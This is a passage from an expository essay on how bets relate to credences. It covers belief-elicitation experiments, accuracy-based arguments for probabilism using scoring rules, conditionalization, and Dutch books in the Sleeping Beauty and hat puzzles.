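Perhaps the fan's stated probability is wrong, and her bet reflects a credence higher than 70 percent. Heath and Tversky reply that people were already overconfident, especially in their stronger subject. This reply is weak, because someone can be overconfident and still understate how confident she is. An experiment in which nobody stated a probability gives a better answer. Sixty-eight Stanford students priced bets that paid 15 dollars if they won. One group priced bets on a claim, and another priced bets on its opposite. Someone who is more confident of a claim should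 be less confident of its opposite, so confidence alone cannot raise both prices.

People put higher prices on bets about familiar topics. The median price was $7.50 for a bet that more than 85 percent of Stanford undergraduates live in campus housing, and $10 for a bet on the opposite claim. For a similar claim about the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, the median was $3, and for its opposite it was $7. Across all twelve pairs of topics, the average price was $7.12 for familiar claims and $5.96 for unfamiliar ones.

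If we read the Nevada prices as credences, they are 0.20 and 0.47, which add up to only 0.67. Someone who thinks that ignorant people have credences that don't add up to 1 could accept these numbers as an accurate description of the students' ignorance. That view doesn't explain as well why the football fans and political enthusiasts preferred a prediction with vague odds to a lottery with exact ones.

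Heath and Tversky suggest that people who bet stand to gain credit or blame as well as money. A fan who wins can take the credit, and one who loses can call the result an upset. Someone who knows nothing about football gets no credit for a lucky guess and looks ignorant after a bad one. If so, the bets did not offer the same prizes, which is the problem the bathing suit case raised for Christensen's principle. A defender of expected utility can then say that the fans broke no axiom, because a dollar with pride is a different prize from a dollar without it. But this defence makes bets harder to interpret, because an observer has to know how much pride is at stake in each one.

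Heath and Tversky conclude that it is "exceedingly difficult—if not impossible" to derive people's beliefs from their bets. Later work gives some reason for optimism. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* describes a woman who thinks she has a 60 percent chance of finishing in the top half on a task, but would rather bet on that than on a lottery with a 70 percent chance of winning, because she wants control over the outcome. By comparing people's choices under different conditions, the experimenters isolated this desire for control and measured how much it distorts the beliefs inferred from bets, so that an observer can correct for it.

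### Stating a belief and acting on it

Strategic games also let experimenters compare choices with stated beliefs, because a player's best choice depends on what she expects the other player to do. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), people played 14 two-person games with three actions per player, and said how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each action. On average, players failed to choose the action with the highest expected payoff, given these beliefs, in almost half of the games. Someone choosing at random would miss it in about two thirds, so the players' choices were connected with their stated beliefs, but only loosely.

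Carelessness alone doesn't explain the gap between players' stated beliefs and their choices. *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* uses a statistical model that allows for random error, and the data still contradict the hypothesis that players acted on their stated beliefs. People seemed to pay more attention to their opponent's incentives when they stated a belief than when they played. This makes it hard to know what a player "really" believed, since thinking about the question may have changed the answer.

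Wolff and Bauer (2018) propose that people are uncertain about their own beliefs. In their model, a player has a distribution of possible beliefs that she cannot inspect, and she draws one each time she needs a belief. She might say that her opponent will choose the first action with probability 0.7 and a minute later act on 0.5. Yang (2023) suggests instead that people are often unsure how to turn a belief into a decision, which weakens the link between the two even when the belief is stable. For the belief step, this means that a player may have no single credence for her action to reveal if Wolff and Bauer are right, whereas on Yang's explanation she has one but her action is a poor guide to it.

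Economists often pay people for accurate statements of belief, hoping that money will make them careful and honest. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a popular payment method in a case where they knew what an honest answer would be. They told students the chance, for example 8 in 10, that a random draw would select a red urn instead of a blue one, and then asked them how likely red was. Each answer set the student's chance of winning 8 dollars if the urn was red and their chance if it was blue.

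An answer of 0.8 wins with probability 96 percent if the urn is red and 36 percent if it is blue. If the chance of red is 80 percent, that answer wins with probability 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 36 = 84 percent overall. An answer of 0.7 wins with probability 91 percent if the urn is red and 51 percent if it is blue, or 83 percent overall. Answering 0.7 instead of the honest 0.8 therefore lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, and it raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue by 15 points.

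Sixty students saw these winning chances on the screen as they answered, and 41.5 percent of their answers differed from the probability the experimenters had given them. Another 60 learned only that an accurate answer would give them the best chance of winning, and 21.7 percent of their answers differed. When the correct answer was not 50 percent, the rates were 52.8 and 20.3 percent, and students who saw the winning chances tended to move their answers towards 50. The experimenters also offered 162 students the same pairs of winning chances without asking for a belief, and most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance.

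Many of the students who saw the winning chances therefore acted as if the probability of red were 0.7 when they had just read that it was 0.8. They probably did not believe it was 0.7, since most students who had less reason to hedge gave the right number. Treating their choices as a direct record of belief would be a mistake, and such mistakes can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men had been more confident than women of winning a tournament. When participants were not shown the winning chances, men's average credence that they would come first was about 15 percentage points higher than that of women who had performed as well. When they were shown the chances, the gap was 4 points and was not statistically significant.

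All these results concern the descriptive question. They show that people's bets and stated beliefs often differ, and roughly by how much, but most of them rely on the assumption that what a person says is a better sign of her belief than what she chooses. The experiment with the red urn relies on this assumption least, because the experimenters supplied the probability. None of the results shows that a *rational* person's bets would differ from her credences. Christensen's norm applies only to ideally rational people, so he could say that proud football fans and hedging students fall short of it.

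### Consistent beliefs and justified beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues address the normative question directly. They argue that obeying Savage's axioms is neither sufficient nor necessary for having rational beliefs.

To argue that it is not sufficient, they describe a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. He makes every decision by maximising expected utility and updates his beliefs by the usual rule. When he fails his exams, he concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate him, because no evidence can lower a credence of 1. He is deluded, though his preferences can obey every axiom. The Sahara traveller's 99-cent price for rain showed that consistent prices can be absurd, and the student's case shows that learning from experience need not correct the absurdity.

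Forbidding certainty about anything that might be false helps less than one might hope, because a student can still start out nearly certain that he is a great economist. Suppose his credence is 0.999999 and he thinks an ordinary economist is ten times as likely as a great one to fail an exam. Each failure divides his odds of being great by ten, so he must fail six exams before he thinks he is about as likely to be ordinary as great. The problem is his starting credence, which the axioms don't determine.

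Gilboa and colleagues compare two coins to show that the axioms are not necessary. You have tossed your own coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads. A stranger hands you another coin that you know nothing about. If you must give each coin a single probability of heads, symmetry suggests 0.5 for both, although you have plenty of evidence for the first and none for the second. They say such probabilities cannot distinguish symmetry we know about from symmetry that comes from ignorance.

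That is true of the two numbers, but a defender of precise credences can point to how they would change with new evidence. Suppose you begin by treating every possible bias as equally likely for each coin, and then you toss each coin ten more times and get ten heads. Your credence in heads on the next toss is now about 0.505 for your own coin and 11/12, or about 0.92, for the stranger's. So a single probability function can represent the difference in evidence. Gilboa and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply and answer that it only moves the problem, because we now need a reason for the starting probabilities of the biases. They also point out that most real questions have no such symmetry. A Martian who knows nothing about the Earth would have no good reason to think the probability of war here is 50 percent, and they think it more rational for him to admit his ignorance.

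This bears on Savage's axiom that a rational person can compare any two acts. The other main axioms can supply reasons for preferences. For example, if you have reasons to prefer one plan to a second and the second to a third, you can combine them into a reason to prefer the first to the third. The comparability axiom requires a preference without supplying a reason for any.

Gilboa and colleagues also argue that betting arguments put preference and belief in the wrong order. They imagine that Bob must choose between a sure result and one that depends on whether there will be a nuclear war in Asia within five years. It would be strange for him to have a preference before he has thought about how likely such a war is. His preference should come from his credence, so it can't justify that credence. This seems right about Bob, though a defender of Savage could answer that the axioms test whether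 Bob's opinions are consistent with each other, however he arrived at them.

Many economists hold that beliefs are rational as long as they are consistent. Gilboa and colleagues report several reasons for this view. It avoids endless disputes about what rationality is, and it lets economists apply one theory to people with very different opinions. Economists already treat tastes this way, since disliking broccoli is not considered irrational. People have to do something, and we can count whatever they do as what they prefer. People with inconsistent preferences should also lose money and eventually drop out of the market.

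Gilboa and colleagues answer that rationality constrains beliefs in a way it doesn't constrain tastes. It doesn't tell anyone whether to like the smell of tobacco, but it does rule out believing that smoking is harmless to health. Counting whatever Bob does as his preference guarantees that he has preferences, but not that they obey the other axioms or make sense. The appeal to the market is most convincing for decisions people face repeatedly, where they have enough evidence to form probabilities anyway. The argument about theoretical convenience is more persuasive as advice to economists than as an account of rationality. The student still has good reason to change his opinion of himself, even if an economist has good reason not to judge it.

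The demand for consistency has more force against Nora than against the Martian, because she makes definite choices that conflict. Suppose she learns that the ball is not yellow before choosing a bet. Whether yellow would have paid 0 or 100 dollars, she now faces the same choice between a bet on red and a bet on black. To follow her original preferences, she must take red if yellow would have paid nothing and black if it would have paid 100 dollars. She must therefore either let a payment she can no longer receive affect her decision or abandon a plan she preferred. Nehring (2016) concedes that such difficulties over time can be disconcerting but doubts that they are fatal. If the dislike of unknown odds is rational, he suggests, the difficulties may be real ones that we have to get used to.

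Gilboa and colleagues call a choice irrational if it conflicts with reason and the person might well change it after thinking it through. Experiments can help answer the normative question under this standard, because we can explain the sure-thing principle to people like Nora and see whether they change their choices. Many still prefer known odds, which is some evidence that their preference is not a careless mistake. The evidence is far from conclusive, though, since the graduate student would also keep his opinion after a long talk with his professors.

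## A forecaster scored for accuracy instead of money

Gilboa and colleagues objected that a preference should come from a credence and so cannot justify it. One way to avoid this objection is to leave preferences out and judge credences by how close they are to the truth. The best-known argument of this kind is in Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998). He thinks the Dutch book shows at most that certain credences are imprudent, and that to prove they are a failure of knowledge, we would need to show that they represent the world badly.

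A plain belief is either right or wrong, but a credence can be closer to the truth or further from it. Joyce explains this by distinguishing guesses from estimates. Suppose a baseball player gets five hits in his next ten turns at bat. Guesses of three and nine are both wrong. As estimates, three is better than nine, and even 3.27 can be sensible, although nobody can get 3.27 hits. Joyce, like Konek, treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one.

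### An error Ruth can avoid in any weather

A *scoring rule* is a formula that measures how far a credence is from the truth. The best-known is the squared error, or Brier score, which the meteorologist George Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. A credence c scores (1 − c)² if the proposition is true and c² if it is false, so lower scores are better.

Ruth, from the Dutch book argument, has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. If it rains, her squared errors are 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, which add up to 0.52. If it stays dry, the two errors swap and the total is the same. Someone with credence 0.5 in each scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. Ruth can therefore work out that those credences are closer to the truth than hers without knowing whether it will rain.

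We can see why by plotting credence in rain as distance east and credence in no rain as distance north. The truth is at (1, 0) if it rains and at (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the credences that obey the laws of probability lie on the straight line between those points. Ruth's credences are off the line, at (0.6, 0.6). Moving them to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings them closer to the truth whether or not it rains.

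Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a general version for any finite list of propositions. If a person's credences break the laws of probability, another set that obeys them has a lower total error however things turn out. If they obey the laws, no other set does at least as well in every case. The argument needs this converse, just as the Dutch book argument needs its own, because if every set of credences could be beaten in this way, Ruth would have no reason to change hers.

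The theorem of Predd and colleagues covers many scoring rules besides squared error, as long as the rule is continuous (a tiny change in credence never makes the score jump) and *proper*. A rule is proper if a person always expects a better score from announcing her own credence than from announcing any other number. For example, someone with credence 0.6 in rain expects a squared error of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 if she announces 0.6, and a worse 0.2425 if she announces 0.65. Predd and colleagues also assume that the total error is the sum of the errors for each proposition, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) replaces that assumption with much weaker conditions.

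### Why the error must be squared, or something like it

The simplest measure of error is the unsquared distance between the credence and the truth. By this measure, Ruth scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and so does the person with credences of 0.5, so she has no reason to prefer their credences.

In a worse case, someone will draw one ball from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball. A person with credence 1/3 in each colour has a total distance of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A person with credence 0 in every colour has a total distance of only 1, even though one of the three must be drawn. The plain distance isn't proper, either, because someone with credence 0.6 expects a distance of 0.48 if she reports 0.6, but 0.47 if she reports 0.65 and 0.40 if she reports 1.

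The accuracy argument therefore depends on a good reason to exclude the plain distance. De Finetti didn't need one when he replaced bets with a penalty for inaccurate forecasts. In Joyce's retelling, a miser gets a dollar for stating her forecasts and must repay part of it according to their squared error. She wants money, so she will try to reduce whatever penalty the experimenter chooses. Joyce's ideal believer wants only accuracy, so Joyce has to show that the penalty measures inaccuracy.

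He tried to do this with six conditions on any reasonable measure. One is that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be less inaccurate than either. His reason is that if a change in someone's credences doesn't make them more accurate, going further in the same direction shouldn't either. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, replies that the condition doesn't follow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* explains, Joyce's reason shows only that the halfway set can't be more inaccurate than the other two. By the plain distance, credences of 0.6 in both a claim and its negation are as inaccurate as credences of 0.5 or 0.55 in both. This breaks Joyce's condition but is compatible with his reason. Maher also proves that the argument fails if the condition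 is weakened to what the reason supports.

In 2009 Joyce offered a different argument. If all you know about a coin is that its chance of landing heads is 0.6, your evidence requires a credence of 0.6. But if you expected some other credence to score at least as well under the correct scoring rule, you could reasonably switch to it. So the correct rule must be proper. Hájek objected that not every reasonable credence could match a chance. For instance, Ruth can reasonably be half-confident of a mathematical claim, but it is hard to see how the claim could have a chance of one half.

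Williams and Pettigrew start instead from Ramsey's remark that if you are going to have the same degree of confidence that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best degree is the proportion that are. Suppose you must have the same credence x in three propositions, exactly one of which is true. The squared error is (1 − x)² + 2x², which is smallest when x is 1/3. The plain distance is 1 + x, which is smallest when x is 0. Williams and Pettigrew show that if we accept Ramsey's remark, and assume that rules are continuous and that errors add up, only the proper rules are left. This is the most persuasive of the three arguments, but someone who likes the plain distance could still say that when most of the propositions are false, a person who must treat them all alike should go with the majority.

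### Can it be reasonable to have credences that others beat?

Even with the right scoring rule, it may not be irrational to have credences that are certain to score worse than some others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes an objection by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. Suppose you know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and your credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Some credences, such as 0.55 in heads and 0.45 in tails, score better than yours however the coin lands. But every pair that does so has a credence other than 0.7 in heads, so you would have to ignore your evidence to adopt it.

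We can answer by weighting the results by the known chance of 0.7. Your average squared error is then 0.51, compared with 0.465 for credences of 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.42 for credences of 0.7 and 0.3, which also fit the evidence. Pettigrew has turned this idea into an argument for matching credences to known chances. It assumes that we should reject an option if some alternative does better on average under every possible chance. According to the encyclopedia, a full justification would also have to explain why we should defer to chances in this way.

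Another objection is that Ruth could do better by having fewer opinions. If she kept a credence of 0.5 in rain and had no credence in no rain, her total error would be 0.25 instead of 0.50. Averaging the errors doesn't solve the problem, because a person whose only opinion was that it will either rain or not would have an average error of 0. So the comparison should be between people who have opinions on the same questions. A related problem with adding up errors arises in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, where someone may have the same credence more than once.

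The argument also assumes that credences don't affect whether the propositions they are about are true. The encyclopedia describes a mind reader who controls whether a proposition is true. If you have credence 0.8 in it and 0.1 in its negation, he makes it true. If you have any other credences, he makes it false if you think it likely and true if you don't. Some other credences would be more accurate than 0.8 and 0.1 if the facts stayed fixed, but here they are less accurate. The same kind of interference was a problem for bets.

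### Choosing in advance how to learn

Probabilism concerns a person's credences at one time. The usual rule for changing them is *conditionalization*. When you learn something, your new credence in a proposition should be your earlier credence in it on the supposition that what you learned is true. The forecaster with two weather models followed this rule when rain raised her credence in the first model from 0.5 to about 0.78. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only rule that maximizes expected *epistemic utility*, a measure of how good it is to have certain credences given how the world actually is.

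We can work this out for the forecaster using squared error as the measure of epistemic utility. She plans to have credence x in the first model if it rains and credence y if it doesn't. The first model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and the second gives it 0.2, so her credence that the first is right and it rains is 0.35, and her credence that the second is right and it rains is 0.10. Rain therefore adds 0.35(1 − x)² + 0.10x² to her expected error, which is smallest when x is 0.35/0.45, or about 0.78. If it stays dry, the best y is 0.15/0.55, or about 0.27. With this plan she expects an error of about 0.19, compared with 0.25 if she ignored the weather and kept her credence at 0.5. The general proof treats each possible piece of evidence separately in the same way and works for any proper rule.

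The theorem assumes that the person's credences already obey the laws of probability. Otherwise her expected error could depend on how she divided up the possibilities, which is why Joyce avoided expected accuracy in his own argument. The theorem also assumes that she knows in advance which things she might learn, that exactly one of them is true, and that she will become certain of it. Finally, it assumes that she cares only about the average error, even if another plan would protect her better against the worst case. Briggs and Pettigrew avoid this last assumption in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, where they show that if someone's plan doesn't fit her present credences, some other combination of credences and plan is certain to have a lower total error.

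The forecaster's expectations also depend on her starting credences, so she can't use the theorem to judge whether either model is any good. Adlam objects to using epistemic utilities to test many-worlds quantum mechanics.

*What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) describes a practical counterpart to the theorem, from Peter Brown in 1976. Brown argued that if you will have to make a decision after learning something, you should expect to decide best if you conditionalize. A short proof in *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) works whether the utilities measure money or accuracy, because it uses only the fact that some options have higher expected utility than others.

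### The squared error as an average over bets

The connection between accuracy and betting is even closer than this. Suppose a woman has credence c in rain and values every dollar equally. A machine offers her a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it rains, at a random price between 0 and 1 dollar, with every price equally likely. She buys the ticket if the price is below c dollars. We can then compare her results with those of someone who knew whether it would rain.

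Suppose c is 0.7. If it rains, she should have bought at any price, but she refuses when the price is above c, which happens 30 percent of the time. The gain she misses falls from 30 cents at a price of 70 cents to nothing at a price of a dollar, averaging 15 cents, so her average loss is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 dollars. If it stays dry, she should never have bought. She buys 70 percent of the time and pays 35 cents on average when she does, so her average loss is 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245 dollars.

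If it rains, a forecaster with credence c in rain has refused a fraction 1 − c of the prices and missed an average gain of (1 − c)/2 on those, so she loses (1 − c)²/2. If it doesn't rain, she has bought at a fraction c of the prices and paid c/2 on average, so she loses c²/2. Each loss is half her squared error.

This explains why the squared error is proper. Suppose a person has credence c but buys tickets as if her credence were x. Her expected loss, calculated from c, is ½[c(1 − c) + (x − c)²]. This is smallest when x equals c, so she can't expect to gain by acting on any other credence. The plain distance couldn't measure such losses, because under it, someone 60 percent confident of rain would expect to do better by acting as if she were certain.

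The calculation assumes that people buy whenever the price is below their credence, which is the disputed premise of the Dutch book argument. If Ruth does this and the machine offers her a ticket on rain and another on no rain, each at its own random price, she will lose 26 cents on average, compared with 25 for someone with credences of 0.5. But if she follows Hedden's rule, she will buy only at prices below 50 cents and will also lose 25. So a defender of Hedden could agree that her credences are less accurate and deny that they cost her anything.

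### Other decisions and other scores

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that the squared error is one case of a general pattern. Any decision between two options can work like a choice of whether to buy a ticket. Strengthening the dam is like paying $1 million for a ticket that pays $1 billion if there is a flood, so the price is 0.001 of the prize.

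Now let m(q) be the importance of tickets whose price is a fraction q of the prize, which depends on how often a person expects to meet them and how much will be at stake. Her average loss from having credence c is

- ∫ (1 − q) m(q) dq, from q = c to 1, if the proposition is true, and
- ∫ q m(q) dq, from q = 0 to c, if it is false.

Every such m gives a scoring rule under which nobody expects a better score from a credence other than her own. If m gives some weight to every range of prices, the rule is strictly proper, meaning she expects every other credence to score worse. Apart from a few odd cases, every proper rule comes from some such m. When m weights all prices equally, the rule is a multiple of the squared error.

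If m(q) is 1/(q(1 − q)), so that prices near 0 and 1 get the most weight, the loss is −ln c if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − c) if it is false, which is the logarithmic score. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of a house fire, where the difference between credences of 1 percent and 0.01 percent could decide whether to buy insurance. For rain, he thinks a rule that emphasises prices near 0.5 is better, because his decisions about umbrellas and picnics depend on whether rain is more likely than not.

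Levinstein concludes that a scoring rule summarises the decisions a person expects to face. This explains why we should use proper rules and how to choose among them, two questions that Joyce found difficult. Proper rules measure the expected loss from acting on a credence, and the right one for a person depends on her future decisions.

Her choice of scoring rule also affects which evidence she should look for. Suppose Alice is 50 percent confident that her baseball team will win. She can find out who is pitching, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or try a source that has a 20 percent chance of revealing the result and otherwise tells her nothing. Under squared error, she should find out who is pitching, because her expected penalty will be 0.1875 instead of 0.2. Under the logarithmic score, she should try the other source, because her expected penalty will be about 0.55 instead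 of 0.56.

Levinstein assumes that the person maximises expected utility and has credences that obey the laws of probability, since otherwise she would be open to a Dutch book. His account explains why someone who already obeys those laws should want her credences to be accurate. Because it assumes probabilism, it can't be an independent argument for it.

### Is accuracy valuable because it is useful?

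A pragmatist can say that accuracy is usefulness averaged over decisions we haven't yet faced. An opponent can reply that the usefulness of accurate credences is a by-product of their accuracy. Schervish's theorem can't settle this, because it lets us derive the score from the decisions and vice versa.

The monk who looks across the valley at Everest is a better test. Nothing is at stake for him in any decision, so for a pragmatist all his possible credences are equally good. But if the mountain is Everest, a credence of 0.9 that it is Everest surely represents the world better than 0.1. A pragmatist could borrow Elliott's idea and consider how useful the credence would be if the monk began to want things. That gives the right answer, but the pragmatist's opponent will ask why the monk should care about the needs of someone he will never become.

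Another problem is that different credences can produce the same bets. Clara pays up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, either because her credence in rain is 0.7 or because it is 0.5 and money matters more to her on wet days. If it rains, her average loss at random prices is 4.5 cents in both cases, but her squared error is 0.09 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. We could measure her losses in utility instead of dollars, but we would need to know how much a dollar matters to her when it rains, which her choices don't reveal.

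Pettigrew says that credences have two roles, to represent the world and to guide action, and he treats neither kind of value as a by-product of the other. He says there is an argument for probabilism from each role. The accuracy argument shows that credences violating the laws of probability represent the world less well than they could. The Dutch book argument is meant to show that such credences guide action badly. De Finetti had already given an argument of each kind. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that both led him to the same concept of coherence, and they study when this remains true for other proper scoring rules.

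The agreement between the betting and accuracy arguments helps the case for probabilism, because someone who rejects the link between credences and prices can still accept the accuracy argument. But it doesn't justify the step from acting as if outcomes have probabilities to believing that they do. The accuracy argument starts from a person's credences, so it can't show that someone who acts as if the probability of rain is 0.7 has that credence.

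The formula for expected loss provides a limited link between betting and belief. A woman with credence 0.5 who buys tickets as if her credence were 0.7 expects to lose an extra 0.2²/2, or 2 cents, on each random offer. So if she is rational, values every dollar equally and buys at any price up to 70 cents but no higher, her credence must be 0.7. We can infer what she believes from what she buys, but not whether her belief is reasonable. As *Unifying Epistemic and Practical Rationality* points out, expected utility theory starts with a rational credence and uses it to work out what to do.

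The accuracy argument doesn't justify the truth step either. If the Sahara traveller has credences of 0.99 in rain and 0.01 in no rain, his squared error is 0.0002 if it rains and 1.9602 if it doesn't. Any other credences would have a larger error in at least one case, so the argument gives no grounds for criticizing him. There would be grounds if he knew that the chance of rain was 1 percent. His expected squared error would then be about 1.94, compared with about 0.02 for credences that matched the chance. This criticism relies on a known chance as well as the laws of probability.

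## Sleeping Beauty: when fair betting odds and belief differ

Arguments from bets and from accuracy usually assume that each bet and each credence counts once. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga published in 2000, a woman may bet on the same coin toss twice without knowing it. Most philosophers agree on how much she should pay for each bet but disagree about how confident she should be in the outcome.

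### One waking or two

On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty that they will put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they will give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. What should her credence in heads be?

*Halfers* answer 1/2 because Beauty's credence was 1/2 on Sunday and waking up seems to give her no new evidence, since she knew she would wake up however the coin landed. *Thirders* answer 1/3. Elga argued that if Beauty learned it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers need not toss the coin until Monday night. So before she learns the day, "heads and Monday" must be as likely for her as "tails and Monday". "Tails and Tuesday" must be just as likely, because nothing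 she can observe distinguishes it from "tails and Monday". Each of the three possibilities therefore has probability 1/3.

Beauty's beliefs about what day it is are *self-locating*, meaning they concern who, where or when she is rather than what the world as a whole is like. David Lewis, who defended 1/2, gave each of the two tails wakings a credence of 1/4. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she rules out the Tuesday waking, and the usual rule for learning raises her credence in heads to 2/3. This is hard to accept for a fair coin that may not have been tossed yet. *Double halfers* therefore hold that her credence should be 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday.

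Suppose that a bookmaker visits Beauty at each waking and offers to sell her, for q dollars, a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the coin landed heads. If it landed heads, she buys one ticket and gains 1 − q. If it landed tails, she buys two and loses 2q. As assessed on Sunday, always buying has an expected value of ½(1 − q) − ½(2q) = ½ − 1.5q, which is zero when q is 1/3. At a price of 50 cents, she would lose an average of 25 cents per experiment. The only probability in this calculation is the coin's known chance of landing heads, so a halfer can accept it too.

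### Hitchcock's Dutch book

Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, used bets to argue that Beauty's credence in heads must be 1/3 when she wakes. Suppose it is 1/2 both on Sunday and whenever she wakes. On Sunday she accepts an even-money bet of 15 dollars on tails, and at each waking she accepts an even-money bet of 10 dollars on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 dollars and wins 10. If it lands tails, she wins 15 dollars but loses 10 twice, because she wakes twice. Either way, she loses 5 dollars overall.

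A Beauty with credence 1/3 would demand 20 dollars in winnings to risk 10 on heads. She would gain 5 dollars overall if the coin landed heads and lose 5 if it landed tails, which is an ordinary gamble.

If the bookmaker knew more than Beauty, her loss would show only that she was badly informed, so Hitchcock has him sleep and wake on her schedule and take the same drug. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, thinks the important condition is that Beauty understands how the betting works, regardless of what the bookmaker knows.

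This condition defeats a Dutch book that Halpern proposed against thirders. On Sunday, Beauty bets 15 dollars on heads at even money. When she wakes, she takes a bet that wins 10 dollars if the coin landed tails and loses 20 if it landed heads. She loses for certain only if the bookmaker offers the waking bet once. But if he comes only on Monday, she can infer the day from his arrival, so her credence in heads returns to 1/2 and she refuses the bet. If he comes at every waking and the coin landed tails, she wins 10 dollars twice and makes a profit.

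### Bets that are real only when they lose

In *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, Bradley and Leitgeb agree that Beauty must bet as if the probability of heads were 1/3, but deny that this gives her any reason to believe that it is 1/3. They support this with two other cases.

In a case called Forgery, a bookmaker offers you a bet that a fair coin landed heads. If it landed tails, the money is real. If it landed heads, someone has replaced his notes and yours with perfect forgeries. The offer looks the same either way, so your credence in heads should stay at 1/2. But you shouldn't pay anything for the bet, because you would lose real money on tails and win only forgeries on heads.

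A case involving hallucination is closer to Beauty's situation. If the coin landed tails, you receive two real offers of a bet on heads, one after the other. If it landed heads, you receive one real offer and hallucinate another, and you can't tell which is which. You win or lose nothing on a hallucinated bet. When you seem to receive an offer, there are four equally likely possibilities: the first or second real offer after tails, the real offer after heads, and the hallucinated one after heads. An even-money bet of s dollars on heads loses s in two of these, wins s in one and has no effect in the other, so your expected loss is s/4. A ticket that costs q dollars and pays 1 dollar if the coin landed heads has an expected profit of ¼(1 − q) − ½q, so its fair price is 1/3 of a dollar, although your credence in heads is 1/2.

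Beauty's case is the hallucination case with sleep in place of the hallucination and the drug added. Bradley and Leitgeb conclude that philosophers had overlooked a condition on when the price of a bet should match a credence. The two should match only if the bettor can detect any way in which the bet's size or existence depends on whether the proposition is true. Beauty's Tuesday bet on heads exists only if the coin landed tails, so it always loses.

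Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, found this criticism unconvincing but had other serious worries about Hitchcock's argument, so they constructed a new Dutch book. According to Briggs, it targets the credence of 2/3 in heads that Lewis's Beauty has once she learns that it is Monday. For example, on Sunday she pays 15 dollars for a ticket that returns 30 if the coin lands tails. On Monday, after learning the day, she pays 20 dollars for a ticket that returns 30 if it lands heads. She loses 5 dollars either way. Bradley and Leitgeb's condition doesn't protect her from this loss, because she learns that it is Monday exactly once however the coin lands.

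Double halfers avoid this problem because their credence in heads on Monday is still 1/2, but they must give up the usual rule for learning, under which ruling out Tuesday would make heads more likely. Yamada's *Laying Sleeping Beauty to Rest* defends them with an example about secret prisons. You spend 50 weeks in Houston and 50 in Chicago, where your captors move you between two prisons in the middle of each week. They wake you once in each prison and drug you so that you don't know where you are. If you learn that you are not in the second Chicago prison, you have not ruled out any of the Chicago weeks, so you should not become more confident that this is a Houston week.

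Briggs found a problem for the rule that double halfers use. Suppose a friend rolls a die and, if the result is odd, shows Beauty red paper on Monday and, if she wakes again, blue paper on Tuesday. If the result is even, the colours swap. Beauty wakes and sees red. This rules out heads with an even roll, because she would then have seen only blue. Three equally likely combinations of coin and die remain, and one of them has heads. The rule now puts her credence in heads at 1/3, and it would do the same if she had seen blue. The paper seems to have nothing to do with the coin, yet it moves the double halfer's answer from 1/2 to 1/3, while the thirder's answer is 1/3 with or without it.

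### Three players and their hats

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010), in *The Puzzle of the Hats*, describe a case where the credences are undisputed. Alice, Bob and Carol each receive a black or a white hat at random in the dark. Six of the eight possible distributions mix the colours, so the chance of a mixture is 3/4. The players want to maximise the group's winnings, and they buy a ticket for 3 dollars that pays 4 dollars if the colours are mixed.

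When the lights go on, each player sees the other two hats but not her own. At least one player must see two hats of the same colour. The colours are then mixed only if her own hat is different, so her credence that they are mixed is now 1/2. The bookmaker offers her 2 dollars for a ticket that pays him 4 if the colours are mixed. If she sells it, the group is certain to lose 1 dollar. If the colours are mixed, the group gains 1 dollar on its own ticket and loses 2 on the one she sold. If they match, it loses 3 on its own ticket and gains 2 on the one she sold.

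Alice, who sees two matching hats, should refuse to sell for 2 dollars, even though that is the fair price given her credence. Suppose all three players offer to sell whenever they see a match. If all the hats match, Bob and Carol will also offer, and the bookmaker will choose one of the three at random, so Alice's offer adds nothing. If the colours are mixed, only Alice will offer, and the group will lose 2 dollars. The bookmaker is therefore certain to buy from her when selling is a mistake, but buys from her only a third of the time when selling is a good idea. Given that the bookmaker takes her ticket, her credence in a mixture is ½ ÷ (½ + ⅙) = 3/4, which would make 3 dollars the fair price.

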